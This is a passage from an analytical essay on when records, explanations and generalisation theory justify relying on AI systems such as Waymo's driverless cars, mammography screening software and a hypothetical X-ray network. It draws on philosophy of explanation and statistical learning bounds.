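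Crashes with injuries are much more common and allow a firmer conclusion. Waymo analysed its driving in five metropolitan areas and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 841. That works out to about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 at the human rate. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths fell by 95%, or 55 crashes, which works out to about 3 compared with 58 at the human rate. With only about three crashes, chance alone leaves the size of that reduction uncertain, within a range of roughly 85% to 99%.

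The comparison depends on an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had. Waymo starts from police reports and mileage figures for the areas where it operates. It then applies a 32% correction to the injury crashes, because people often don't report minor collisions, whereas Waymo has to report every incident to the federal road safety agency. The correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about three quarters. In 2025, a team of mostly Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a peer-reviewed comparison of this kind, covering 56.7 million miles, which also found far fewer injury crashes.

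Other differences between the two groups of drivers are harder to correct for. The analysis covers city streets only. Waymo's cars often travel empty between rides, with no occupants to injure. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so Waymo would compare less well with an alert and sober driver. On the other hand, Waymo counts every crash its cars are involved in, whoever caused it. These factors could plausibly explain part of the gap, but the human rate is more than five times Waymo's, so they would have to distort the comparison very heavily to explain all of it.

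An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a similar result. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same four cities and years. To make the comparison fair, its researchers read the federal reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles and kept only the roughly 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo.

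### What the average leaves out

The IIHS result varied widely between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, though the sample was small. Waymo's overall figure therefore depends partly on where its cars drive. If Waymo moved most of them from Phoenix to San Francisco, its average advantage would probably shrink even if the software stayed the same.

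Events on freeways in 2026 revealed a larger gap in the record. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November after several entered a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to the motoring site Carscoops.

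Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the construction closure, so the incident would not raise a crash rate, even though driving into a closed road is dangerous. The 271 million miles on city streets could not have shown how the cars would behave at a freeway closure. Several cars made the same mistake, which matters because the zero-failure rule assumes that each mile is an independent trial. Cars running the same software are likely to fail together when they meet the same unusual situation, so a million miles driven by a thousand cars on one weekend is much weaker evidence about such situations than a million miles spread over many roads and seasons.

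### Past safety and prior confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Developers also have evidence from simulations, closed-track trials and design reviews. A Bayesian calculation can in principle combine this evidence with the driving record, but it needs a probability for every possible accident rate before driving starts, and few people could defend all of those probabilities. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this problem. An assessor states only the part of their prior belief that they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumption about the rest.

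Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is so safe that its chance of a serious accident over the distances in question is negligible. Call this confidence $\theta$. If the assessor is wrong, the car has some unknown accident rate $\lambda$ per mile. After $n$ miles without a serious accident, the probability of another $n$ is

$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-2\lambda n}}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda n}}.$$

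A conservative assessor chooses the $\lambda$ that makes this probability as small as possible. The worst case is an intermediate rate, because a car with a very high rate would almost certainly have crashed already, and one with a very low rate would probably get through the next $n$ miles. With $\theta = 0.9$, the worst case is about 0.7 accidents per $n$ miles, which gives a probability of 97%. If the assessor is only 50% confident at the start, the worst-case probability is 83%. For Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who had no prior opinion, it was 50%.

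The result holds for any $n$, so it is useful early on. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses this kind of reasoning to justify a cautious release. A company starts with a few cars, and each stage without accidents supports a longer one. Nobody can show at the start that the cars are as safe as a good driver, but the fleet covers so few miles that the total risk stays small. Expanding faster weakens the guarantee. With $\theta = 0.9$, the chance of driving ten times the previous distance without a serious accident could be as low as 93%.

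As Littlewood and Strigini found, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior confidence, here 90%. Engineers can sometimes justify that confidence for conventional software by checking a simple design line by line, but the developers of a driving network would need to justify it another way. The calculation also assumes that future miles will resemble past ones, which was not true when Waymo's cars moved from city streets to freeways.

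### Updates and monitoring

It assumes, too, that the car stays the same, although companies regularly change their software. Strictly speaking, each update starts a new record at zero. In practice, an assessor may have good reason to think that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed in 2021 how to carry evidence over on that basis. Small doubts can add up, however. If the assessor is 95% confident that the first version is safe enough, and 95% confident that each update is no worse than its predecessor, then after ten updates the guaranteed confidence is only

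$$1 - 11 \times 0.05 = 45\%.$$

Further safe driving restores some of it, but a company that updates its software every few weeks has little time to gather miles on each version.

The MASAI result also comes from an older version of the software. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 came on the market in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer rates. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations, including 737 in which radiologists had found cancer and 200 that preceded an interval cancer. The new version was better on average. It gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, compared with 87.1% for the old one.

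The old version gave the top score to 90 of the interval cancers and the new version to 89, but the update raised 23 cancers to the top score and took it away from 24 others. In a programme that sends only top-scored examinations to two radiologists, the 24 women whose cancers lost the top score would have had one reader instead of two. The new version also gave the top score to about 5% more examinations overall, which would mean more work for the radiologists.

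Nobody could repeat a five-year trial for every version. A comparison on stored images, like that of Larsen and colleagues, is a reasonable substitute because it measures the new version against one that has passed a trial. But it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new version's marks and scores, so hospitals also need to monitor results after they install an update.

The most important results arrive slowly. If the interval cancer rate were the same as in MASAI's control group, a screening programme would have to follow more than 90,000 women for two years to have a good chance of detecting a 20% rise in that rate. Hospitals can monitor faster signals, such as how many women the readers recall and how often the software gives each score. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a problem that early monitoring caught.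 Google's mammography system had done well on 115,973 stored mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. Researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care, and found a distribution shift that required them to reset its threshold.

Monitoring driverless cars depends on what companies disclose. American operators generally have to report crashes, but they do not have to publish how many miles their cars drive without a human driver. The IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because the company voluntarily publishes its mileage. They said the current reporting system offers no practical way to keep making such comparisons as robotaxi services grow.

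## What an explanation must do to support reliance

Records come only from the places and periods in which people collected them. Suppose the hospital that tested the X-ray network wants to install it next month at a partner hospital, which has a different scanner, older patients and no record of the network's performance. An explanation of the network's success at the first hospital could help justify the decision if it let someone predict how well the network would do at the second. Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is, and their main accounts differ in how much an explanation would let anyone predict.

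### Laws

Hempel and Oppenheim argue in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that people explain an event by deducing it from general laws and facts about the circumstances. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and gives the mercury more room. Then the mercury heats up and expands much more than the glass. The laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer together imply both movements. Hempel and Oppenheim also required every statement in an explanation to be true, not just well supported at the time.

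On this account, explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether the event is already known. A burst tyre does not fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. If an explanation of the X-ray network's accuracy met this standard, the partner hospital could use it to deduce what accuracy to expect with its own scanner and patients.

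Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that Hempel's account fits neural networks however complex they are. The explanation would list every weight in the network and every pixel of a film, and the label would follow from these. The partner hospital could use such a list to predict the label for any of its films, but it could do that just as well by running the network. The list would not show whether the label was correct, because that depends on the patient as well as the weights.

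In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects the proposal for other reasons. One is that many sets of weights would produce equivalent networks, so nobody can verify which set produced an output. This seems mistaken, since the developers can look up the weights in a file. His stronger objection is that Hempel's laws had to be general, whereas a list of weights gives only particular facts about one network. The partner hospital needs a generalisation, for instance that a shadow of a certain density in the lung raises the score on any scanner.

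Even a true generalisation may explain nothing. In an example of Wesley Salmon's, Mr Jones regularly takes birth control pills, and no man who does so becomes pregnant, so Mr Jones will not become pregnant. The deduction is valid, but the pills make no difference. Similarly, if all the networks a vendor trained on a certain computer are accurate, the vendor could deduce that its network, which was trained on that computer, is accurate. If the choice of computer made no difference, the partner hospital would learn nothing from this about how accurate the network would be on its own films.

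### Mechanisms and contrasts

Biologists rarely explain by citing laws. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) argued that they describe mechanisms, which are parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain result from certain starting conditions. In a nerve cell, for example, a change in voltage pushes on a charged section of a protein, the section turns and opens a channel, and sodium flows in. A complete description leaves no gaps between the steps and includes the conditions the steps need, such as a suitable temperature and acidity.

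The parts of the X-ray network are its units, and their activities might include detecting edges and combining them into the outline of a rib. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability, in a broad sense, as the search for explanations of this kind. Such an explanation would allow some predictions about how the network would perform at the partner hospital. For instance, if one step in the mechanism treats bright patches as dense tissue, that step will go wrong on films stored with the colours inverted.

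However, a more detailed description does not necessarily apply more widely. Machamer and colleagues distinguish a description's level of detail from its scope. The scheme in which DNA produces RNA and RNA produces protein holds in nearly all species, while an equally simple scheme, in which viral RNA produces protein directly, holds only for some viruses. A complete wiring diagram of the X-ray network could be true in every detail without showing how diseased lungs look on another scanner.

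In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The question depends on the alternatives the person asking has in mind and the kind of reason they want. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may be wondering why he didn't eat a pear, or why he didn't refuse. A good answer favours what happened over those alternatives. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) notes that, for philosophers of this school, no explanation is ideal in every context.

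This helps explain why people can misunderstand each other when they discuss explainable networks. A radiologist may want to know why a film got the label "pneumonia" rather than "no pneumonia". The partner hospital wants to know why the network gives correct labels at the first hospital, when another network with the same score might fail elsewhere. A good answer for the radiologist may be useless to the hospital. Räz likewise recommends contrasting models and datasets as well as inputs, though he denies that every explanation needs a contrast.

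But van Fraassen lets the context determine what kind of reason is relevant, and Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that he put no real limits on this. A hospital could therefore get an answer that suits its question but doesn't support a prediction.

### Interventions and invariance

Woodward's account of explanation, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), bears most directly on reliance. He holds that an explanation must show how the outcome would have differed under different circumstances. For example, the gas law $PV = nRT$ explains the pressure in a sealed container because it also gives the pressure at other temperatures and volumes.

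Correlations can give misleading answers to such questions. Storms tend to follow a falling barometer, because low air pressure causes both. To test whether the barometer causes the storms, Woodward imagines choosing a needle position with a random number generator and nailing the needle there. The storms would come and go as before. He calls such a change an intervention, meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the thing it alters. A relationship can explain an outcome if it still holds under at least some interventions, and its invariance is the range of changes under which it holds.

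In an example Woodward borrows from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, someone drives a car on a flat, dry road and draws up an accurate table of how its top speed depends on the position of the accelerator. The table is good enough for driving on that road, and it has some explanatory value, because pressing the accelerator does change the speed. But it would be wrong on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic cleaned the spark plugs, whereas the principles of engine design and thermodynamics would still hold. A score of 95% at one hospital is like the table because it also depends on the conditions in which it was measured.

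The X-ray network's accuracy depends on how the disease relates to the film and how the film relates to the score. The network's weights fix the second relationship, so it is the same at every hospital that installs the network. The first can change with the scanner, the patients and the way staff store the films. Suppose the network relies on a printed label in the corner of the film. The label is correlated with pneumonia but does not cause it, so changing the label changes the score without changing whether the patient is ill. A true explanation of the network therefore identifies the features whose relationship to the disease the partner hospital has to check.

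Passing an intervention test in one setting is not enough, because a causal relationship can depend on its surroundings. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a woman whose genes give her dark skin. People in her racist society deny her an education because of her skin, so she cannot read. Changing those genes would have changed whether she could read in that society, but would have made no difference in a society without such discrimination.

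Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argued that explanations become deeper when they turn such background conditions into variables. Galileo's law relates the time an object takes to fall to the height it falls from, but it fails on Mars because it is specific to the Earth's gravity. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they apply on Mars too.

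The same step would help the partner hospital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's score is

$$S = 2x + b,$$

where $x$ is the density of a shadow in the lung and $b$ is extra brightness from the scanner, and that the network reports pneumonia when $S$ exceeds 1. The first hospital's scanner adds no brightness, so engineers there might conclude that the network reports pneumonia whenever the density exceeds 0.5. This is true at their hospital. On a scanner with $b = 0.4$, the network would report pneumonia at any density above 0.3, which would cause false alarms. An engineer who knew the full formula could predict these and prevent them by subtracting 0.4 from the score.

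Woodward's account can apply to deep networks, although some philosophers doubt this. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a network's units are so numerous and interconnected that nobody can change one without disturbing the others. But Woodward allows an intervention to disturb any number of later steps, provided that it affects the outcome only through the variable under study. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a small network as a chain of fixed calculations, each of which turns one layer's values into the next layer's. Setting a single unit to zero is then a precise intervention with an exactly repeatable effect on the output, which biologists can seldom achieve. Grimsley is right that the full set of effects would be too large for a person to grasp, but we can still carry out the interventions even if their results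 are hard to summarise.

An explanation needs to summarise how the network behaves, because a hospital can do little with isolated results. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) makes this objection to explanations that only list altered inputs for which the network would have answered differently. A physicist would not accept a list of cases in place of the equation that covers them. The examples support predictions about new films only if a generalisation connects them and holds over a known range.

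### Mechanisms as evidence in medicine

Medical researchers have had a similar debate about when results from one group of patients apply to another. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the outcome, usually from statistics, and evidence that a mechanism connects the two. A statistical association alone may reflect a hidden common cause, and another mechanism may cancel out a known one.

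This Russo–Williamson thesis would be too strict as a rule for action. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis found that deaths from childbed fever in his Vienna clinic fell sharply once doctors disinfected their hands. Many colleagues were unconvinced, partly because he could not offer a mechanism they found credible, and women continued to die of the fever. The thesis also doesn't apply to the claim that the X-ray network is accurate at the first hospital, because that claim is not causal. It is more relevant to the claim that the network will stay accurate when the scanner changes.

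Daniel Steel's 2008 work on extrapolation deals with that kind of claim. Aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Researchers who want to know which animal humans resemble seem to face a circular problem, because to show that the mechanism is the same in humans, they would have to know how it works in humans, and then they would no longer need the animals. Steel proposes comparing only the stages where the species are likely to differ. For aflatoxin, these are mainly steps in how the body processes the poison, and the comparison suggested that rats were the better guide.

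Part of this comparison is unnecessary for the X-ray network, because both hospitals run the same file and every step from pixels to score is therefore identical. The hospitals might still differ in their patients, their scanners, how they store the films, and how their doctors respond to the score. But someone who does not know which features the network uses cannot tell which of the many differences between the hospitals' films matter. An explanation that identifies those features can rule out many of these differences.

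Nancy Cartwright argues that a trial showing that a policy worked "there" is weak evidence that it will work "here". A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which included teaching mothers how to feed their children, appeared to succeed, but a similar one in Bangladesh achieved little. One likely reason is that in many of the Bangladeshi families, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what. The teaching depended on mothers controlling their children's food, a condition nobody in Tamil Nadu had had reason to mention. The X-ray network may also depend on unstated conditions, such as how radiographers position their patients.

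Like London, defenders of trials reply that plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Many therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but two of these drugs turned out to have a more dangerous effect as well. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the two with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

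An explanation of a network could fail in the same way. Engineers might correctly establish that shadows in the lung raise the score but overlook another feature that also raises it. A hospital therefore has good reason to test a prediction based on a mechanism before relying on it for patients. This risk is a weaker objection to using mechanisms to decide what to test, or to recognise that an existing result may not apply in a new setting.

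### How an explanation can change the odds

Evidence for an explanation can provide information that a test score doesn't, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each film at the first hospital has a printed label naming the patient's ward, and most pneumonia patients are on a few wards. An engineer has two explanations for the network's 95% accuracy, which she initially considers equally likely. The network responds either to shadows in the lung or to the label.

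Both explanations imply an accuracy of 95% at the first hospital, so the held-out test leaves the odds at one to one. The engineer then covers the label on 20 new films. If the network responds to the lung, it should still be right 95% of the time. If it responds to the label, its accuracy should drop, say to 60%. The network gets 18 of the 20 films right. This result multiplies the odds in favour of the lung by

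$$\frac{0.95^{18}\times 0.05^{2}}{0.60^{18}\times 0.40^{2}} \approx 61,$$

which raises its probability from 50% to 98%. A more suspicious engineer, who began with odds of nine to one in favour of the label, would now give the lung a probability of 87%. If the network had got only 12 films right, the result would have favoured the label by about 68,000 to one.

Twenty films are enough to choose between the two explanations because their predictions about those films differ so much. Measuring the network's accuracy with any precision would take far more films.

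The result also changes what the engineer should expect at the partner hospital, whose films have no ward labels. Suppose the network would be right there 95% of the time if it responds to the lung and 60% if it responds to the label. Before she covered the labels, she should have expected it to be right 77.5% of the time, and she should now expect about 94%.

Now suppose she had also considered a third explanation, that the network relies on the contrast of the old scanner, and had thought all three equally likely. Covering the label doesn't change the contrast, so this explanation also predicts 95% accuracy on the 20 films. The result would then be strong evidence against the label explanation but would not distinguish between the lung and contrast explanations, which would each end up with a probability of just under 50%. If a network that relies on contrast would be right only 60% of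 the time on the new scanner's films, her expected accuracy at the partner hospital would be only about 77%.

The engineer's forecast for the partner hospital depends on the explanation as well as the experiment. The experiment only measured accuracy on films from the first hospital with their labels covered. The forecast also requires a claim about what the network responds to, and it depends on whether that feature will indicate pneumonia at the partner hospital.

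### Conditions for adding justification

Only an explanation that is true of the network can add to the justification that a record provides. In an experiment that Grimsley describes, Harrison and colleagues trained one network to play the video game *Frogger* and another to produce explanations of its moves. The second learned from people who had explained their own moves in similar situations, so its explanations sounded natural, but nobody had designed it to report how the first network chose its moves. A similar program trained on radiologists' reports might produce the sentence "there is a shadow in the left lung" whether the X-ray network was responding to the lung or the label. Because the sentence would be equally likely in either case, it would not change the odds that the network was responding to the lung. It is also hard to say whether an explanation can simplify and still count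 as true of the network, especially when it explains a single output.

The explanation must also cover the conditions in which people will use the network. The rule that the network reports pneumonia above a density of 0.5 was true at the first hospital but false at the second. Users need an accurate account of the films as well as of the network, because a network that responds to shadows in the lung will still make mistakes where many patients have similar shadows from old tuberculosis scars. Evidence about the disease has to come from outside the network, as *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* also argues.

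Finally, the explanation must come with evidence against rival explanations that fit the test record but predict different results in use. If the hospital intends to use the network only on the scanner and patients it has already tested, the lung and label hypotheses predict the same accuracy, so the hospital does not need to know which is true. Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, similarly think that a good record can be enough for standardised scans of one organ, where new inputs are unlikely to differ much from old ones, and that the risk is greater where inputs vary more. The need for an explanation therefore grows as the intended use differs more from the tests.

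These conditions are demanding, but they don't require certainty or knowledge of every step in the network. The engineer in the example did not examine any weights. An explanation that is 87% likely to be correct can still change a decision, depending on how serious the consequences would be if it were wrong.

### Understanding

Many philosophers who write about opaque networks are more interested in understanding than in reliance. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can use a network to understand the world without understanding the network, provided they have evidence that links the model to the phenomenon. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, disagrees about the ordinary case, in which scientists simply train a network and use its predictions. He describes 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their makers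 used hardly any knowledge of meteorology. He argues that to understand from such a network why a storm occurred, scientists would need to find an explanation in it, and that they typically do not know whether it contains one. He accepts that networks can contribute to understanding less directly, as sources of information for further research.

Whoever is right, the forecasts may be reliable. A farmer can have excellent reasons to trust tomorrow's forecast even if no one understands tomorrow's weather. Understanding a network can also give us reason not to rely on it. If covering the labels had shown that the X-ray network depended on them, the engineer would have understood the network better and had good reason not to install it at the partner hospital.

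People can also feel that they understand something when they do not, so Beisbart leaves the feeling out of his definition of understanding. On his definition, someone understands why something happened only if they have a broadly correct explanation, accept it, can draw conclusions from it and are justified in accepting it. Understanding in this sense would come close to supporting reliance, if the explanation covers the conditions of use. Knoks and Raleigh report that Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for what patients and doctors may get from explanations that do not give the actual reasons for the network's output.

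Páez would replace the word "explanation" for networks with "understanding", which he measures by how successfully a person can use the system. This is a sensible aim for someone designing an interface for doctors. But a doctor at the first hospital could use the X-ray network successfully for years, and learn to anticipate most of its answers, while it relied on the ward labels. Her success would be further evidence of how well the network works at that hospital, but it would give the partner hospital no reason to think the network relies on the lungs rather than the labels.

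## Theories of why trained networks generalise

The engineer learned something about one network by covering the ward labels. A general theory of why trained networks work on new cases could help developers before they had trained or tested anything. Statisticians have had such a theory for simpler models since the 1970s. It doesn't work for deep networks, and researchers disagree about what should replace it.

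### The classical guarantee

A network usually makes fewer errors on its training data than on new cases, because training chose the weights to suit those data. Classical statistical learning theory limits the difference. Its central condition is uniform convergence, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defines using the formula

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^m}\Big[\,|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } h \text{ in } H\,\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

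Here $H$ is the class of models that training can choose from, and $h$ is any model in it. $S$ is a sample of $m$ training cases drawn independently from the distribution $D$. The training error $L_S(h)$ is the share of those cases that $h$ gets wrong, and the true error $L_D(h)$ is the probability that $h$ gets a new case from $D$ wrong. So, except with a small probability $\delta$, the training error of every model in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. A class has uniform convergence if, for any positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, some number of training cases is enough to ensure this for every distribution.

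The guarantee has to hold "for every $h$" because training chooses its model after seeing the data, which Hoeffding's inequality does not allow for.

Whether a class has uniform convergence depends on its capacity. The best-known measure of capacity is the largest number of cases for which the class can fit every possible set of labels. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Each mango is a point on a square, and a simple rule is a straight line with the good mangoes on one side. For three mangoes that are not in a row, some line will fit any combination of labels. For four mangoes, there is always at least one combination that no line fits, so the capacity of straight lines is 3.

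Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class of classifiers has uniform convergence if and only if its capacity is finite. The guarantee is tighter when the capacity is smaller. If a straight line separates 500 labelled mangoes by label, that is good evidence of a real pattern, because for most other labellings of the same mangoes, no line would have worked. A class that can fit any labels would have fitted these too, so its fit is no evidence that it will classify the next mango correctly.

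A neural network's capacity is usually at least as large as its number of weights, so a guarantee based on capacity would require at least as many training cases as weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, such a guarantee is already vacuous for a network with 72 units in its first layer. A vacuous guarantee permits an error rate of 100% or more.

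### Random labels and double descent

Perhaps training reaches only a small part of the class, so that a network's effective capacity is much lower than its number of weights suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned to label all the training images correctly and was right on 86% to 89% of new ones, depending on the settings. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It still learned the label of every training image, but its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. Another network learned 95% of the random labels on roughly a million images in 1,000 categories.

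This rules out any useful classical guarantee for such a network. Uniform convergence has to hold for every distribution, including one with random labels, where the gap between training error and true error was 90 percentage points, so any valid $\varepsilon$ must be at least that large. For the network that had learned the true labels without a mistake, the bound would guarantee only an error rate of at most 90% on new images, which is no better than guessing.

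The techniques developers often use to discourage complicated fits, such as a penalty on large weights, can't be the main explanation either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the ones they were studying, accuracy on new images fell only from 89% to 86%.

Errors in the labels cause a further difficulty. Suppose that 5% of the radiologists' labels are wrong in ways that nobody could predict from the films. Even the best possible network would disagree with 5% of new labels, so a network that fits its training labels perfectly has a gap of at least five percentage points. In the classical theory, the gap shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, but here it would stay at five points or more however many films the developers collected, even though the network might be very good.

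Textbooks also describe a trade-off in how complex a model should be. As a model gets more adjustable numbers, its error on new data first falls, because it captures more of the pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) that the error can fall again, in a pattern called double descent, if the model keeps growing once it is large enough to fit the training data exactly.

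Double descent also occurs in linear models. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it with one that predicts a number from many noisy copies of that number, giving each copy a weight. When there are as many weights as training cases, only one choice of weights fits the data exactly, and it often includes large positive and negative weights that fit the noise in those cases. When there are far more weights, many choices fit exactly. The standard method picks the one with the smallest weights, which spreads them over many copies, so much of the noise cancels out.

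### Bounds for the network that training chose

The classical guarantee applies the same margin to every model in the class. Compression bounds, and the closely related PAC-Bayes bounds, do not. Before looking at the training data, the researcher gives each possible model $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, and the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model then satisfies

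$$L_D(h)\ \le\ L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately and divides the permitted chance of failure, $\delta$, among the models in proportion to their prior weights. A model with a larger prior weight therefore gets a smaller penalty. The researcher can choose the weights in any way that doesn't depend on the training data.

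A common choice of $P$ favours models with short descriptions. If a computer can store a model in $C$ bits, then $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is roughly $C\ln 2$. The X-ray network has 100 million weights and was trained on 100,000 films. At 32 bits per weight, the penalty is about 10,500 percentage points, so the bound rules out no error rate. If the developers could compress the network to one kilobyte without changing its answers, the penalty would fall to about 17 points. They would have to compress it to about 30 bytes to reduce the penalty to three points, the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a test on 2,000 films.

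Dziugaite and Roy obtained what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more weights than training examples. They started from a trained network and searched for the most random noise they could add to its weights without much loss of accuracy. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise needs few digits to describe it, which tightens the bound. For networks that sorted MNIST digits into two groups, they guaranteed error rates of at most 16% to 22%, whereas held-out data gave a limit of about 3%. Their guarantee also applied only to a noisy version of the network, which draws its weights afresh for every image.

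These bounds distinguish true labels from random ones. Wilson reports that Dziugaite and Roy's bounds became vacuous when the labels were random, as expected, because a network that has memorised random labels is hard to compress. Bounds for image classifiers have also improved. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

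Non-vacuous bounds are harder to obtain for language models, partly because the models are so large. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a bound for the LLaMA 2 models applies to versions with only two bits per weight and may not hold for the original models. A bound can also be non-vacuous and still guarantee very little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives one for GPT-2 Small, an early language model that chooses each word or part of a word from a list of about 50,000. Choosing at random gives an error of 15.62 bits. The model's measured error was 7.37 bits, equivalent to guessing among 165 equally likely options, but the bound was 14.84 bits, equivalent to guessing among 29,000.

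Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds much closer to measured performance. They further trained a language model with four billion weights on questions whose answers a program can check, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The penalty in their bound depends only on the change that this training made to the original model, which they compressed drastically. The penalty was about seven or eight percentage points in three of the four areas, which implies that the whole change fits into roughly a kilobyte. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy.

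This took more than 400,000 training questions in each area. The guarantee covers only the compressed model, which kept just 84% to 97% of the uncompressed model's accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the original model was fixed independently of the training questions, which is difficult to check because many of the questions come from public collections that the model's developers may already have used.

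### Simplicity or the structure of the data

Wilson thinks that bounds of this kind, together with a soft preference for simple solutions, remove much of the mystery. The traditional advice was to restrict the class of models. Wilson would allow a very flexible class but have training prefer its simpler members. Suppose someone fits a curve $w_0+w_1x+w_2x^2+\dots+w_{15}x^{15}$ by minimising

$$\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1.$$

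A polynomial can be fitted with a penalty that is larger for higher powers of $x$. The curve will then bend only as far as the data require, so it will be nearly straight if the data lie on a straight line. In Wilson's experiments, this curve predicted new points at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order curve, on both small and large datasets. A similar curve of higher order can fit pure noise exactly and still give a sensible fit to orderly data, much as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did.

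Deep networks seem to acquire a preference of this kind without anyone designing it. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks can often be stored in less memory after training than smaller ones. The usual training method may not be necessary. In one study, researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training error, and its performance on new cases was competitive with that of normally trained networks. Wilson concludes that the great majority of networks that fit the data also generalise.

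Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the word "simple" has changed its meaning. In the classical theory it describes a class of models, whose members can be arbitrarily complicated. A class of ten very long rules is as small as a class of ten short ones and gets the same guarantee. In the new accounts, "simple" describes an individual model. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to success on new cases, and they doubt that there could be one, because a model with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. Counting parameters doesn't solve the problem, because the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter but infinite capacity.

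The compression bound applies to a single network and is tighter when the network has a shorter description, so it looks like a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that it is tight only if the models that fit the data also have short descriptions in a code chosen in advance, which is an assumption about the problem. This seems right, because the theorem would hold equally well for a code that gave the shortest descriptions to the most complicated rules, and the guarantee would be tight whenever one of those rules fitted the data.

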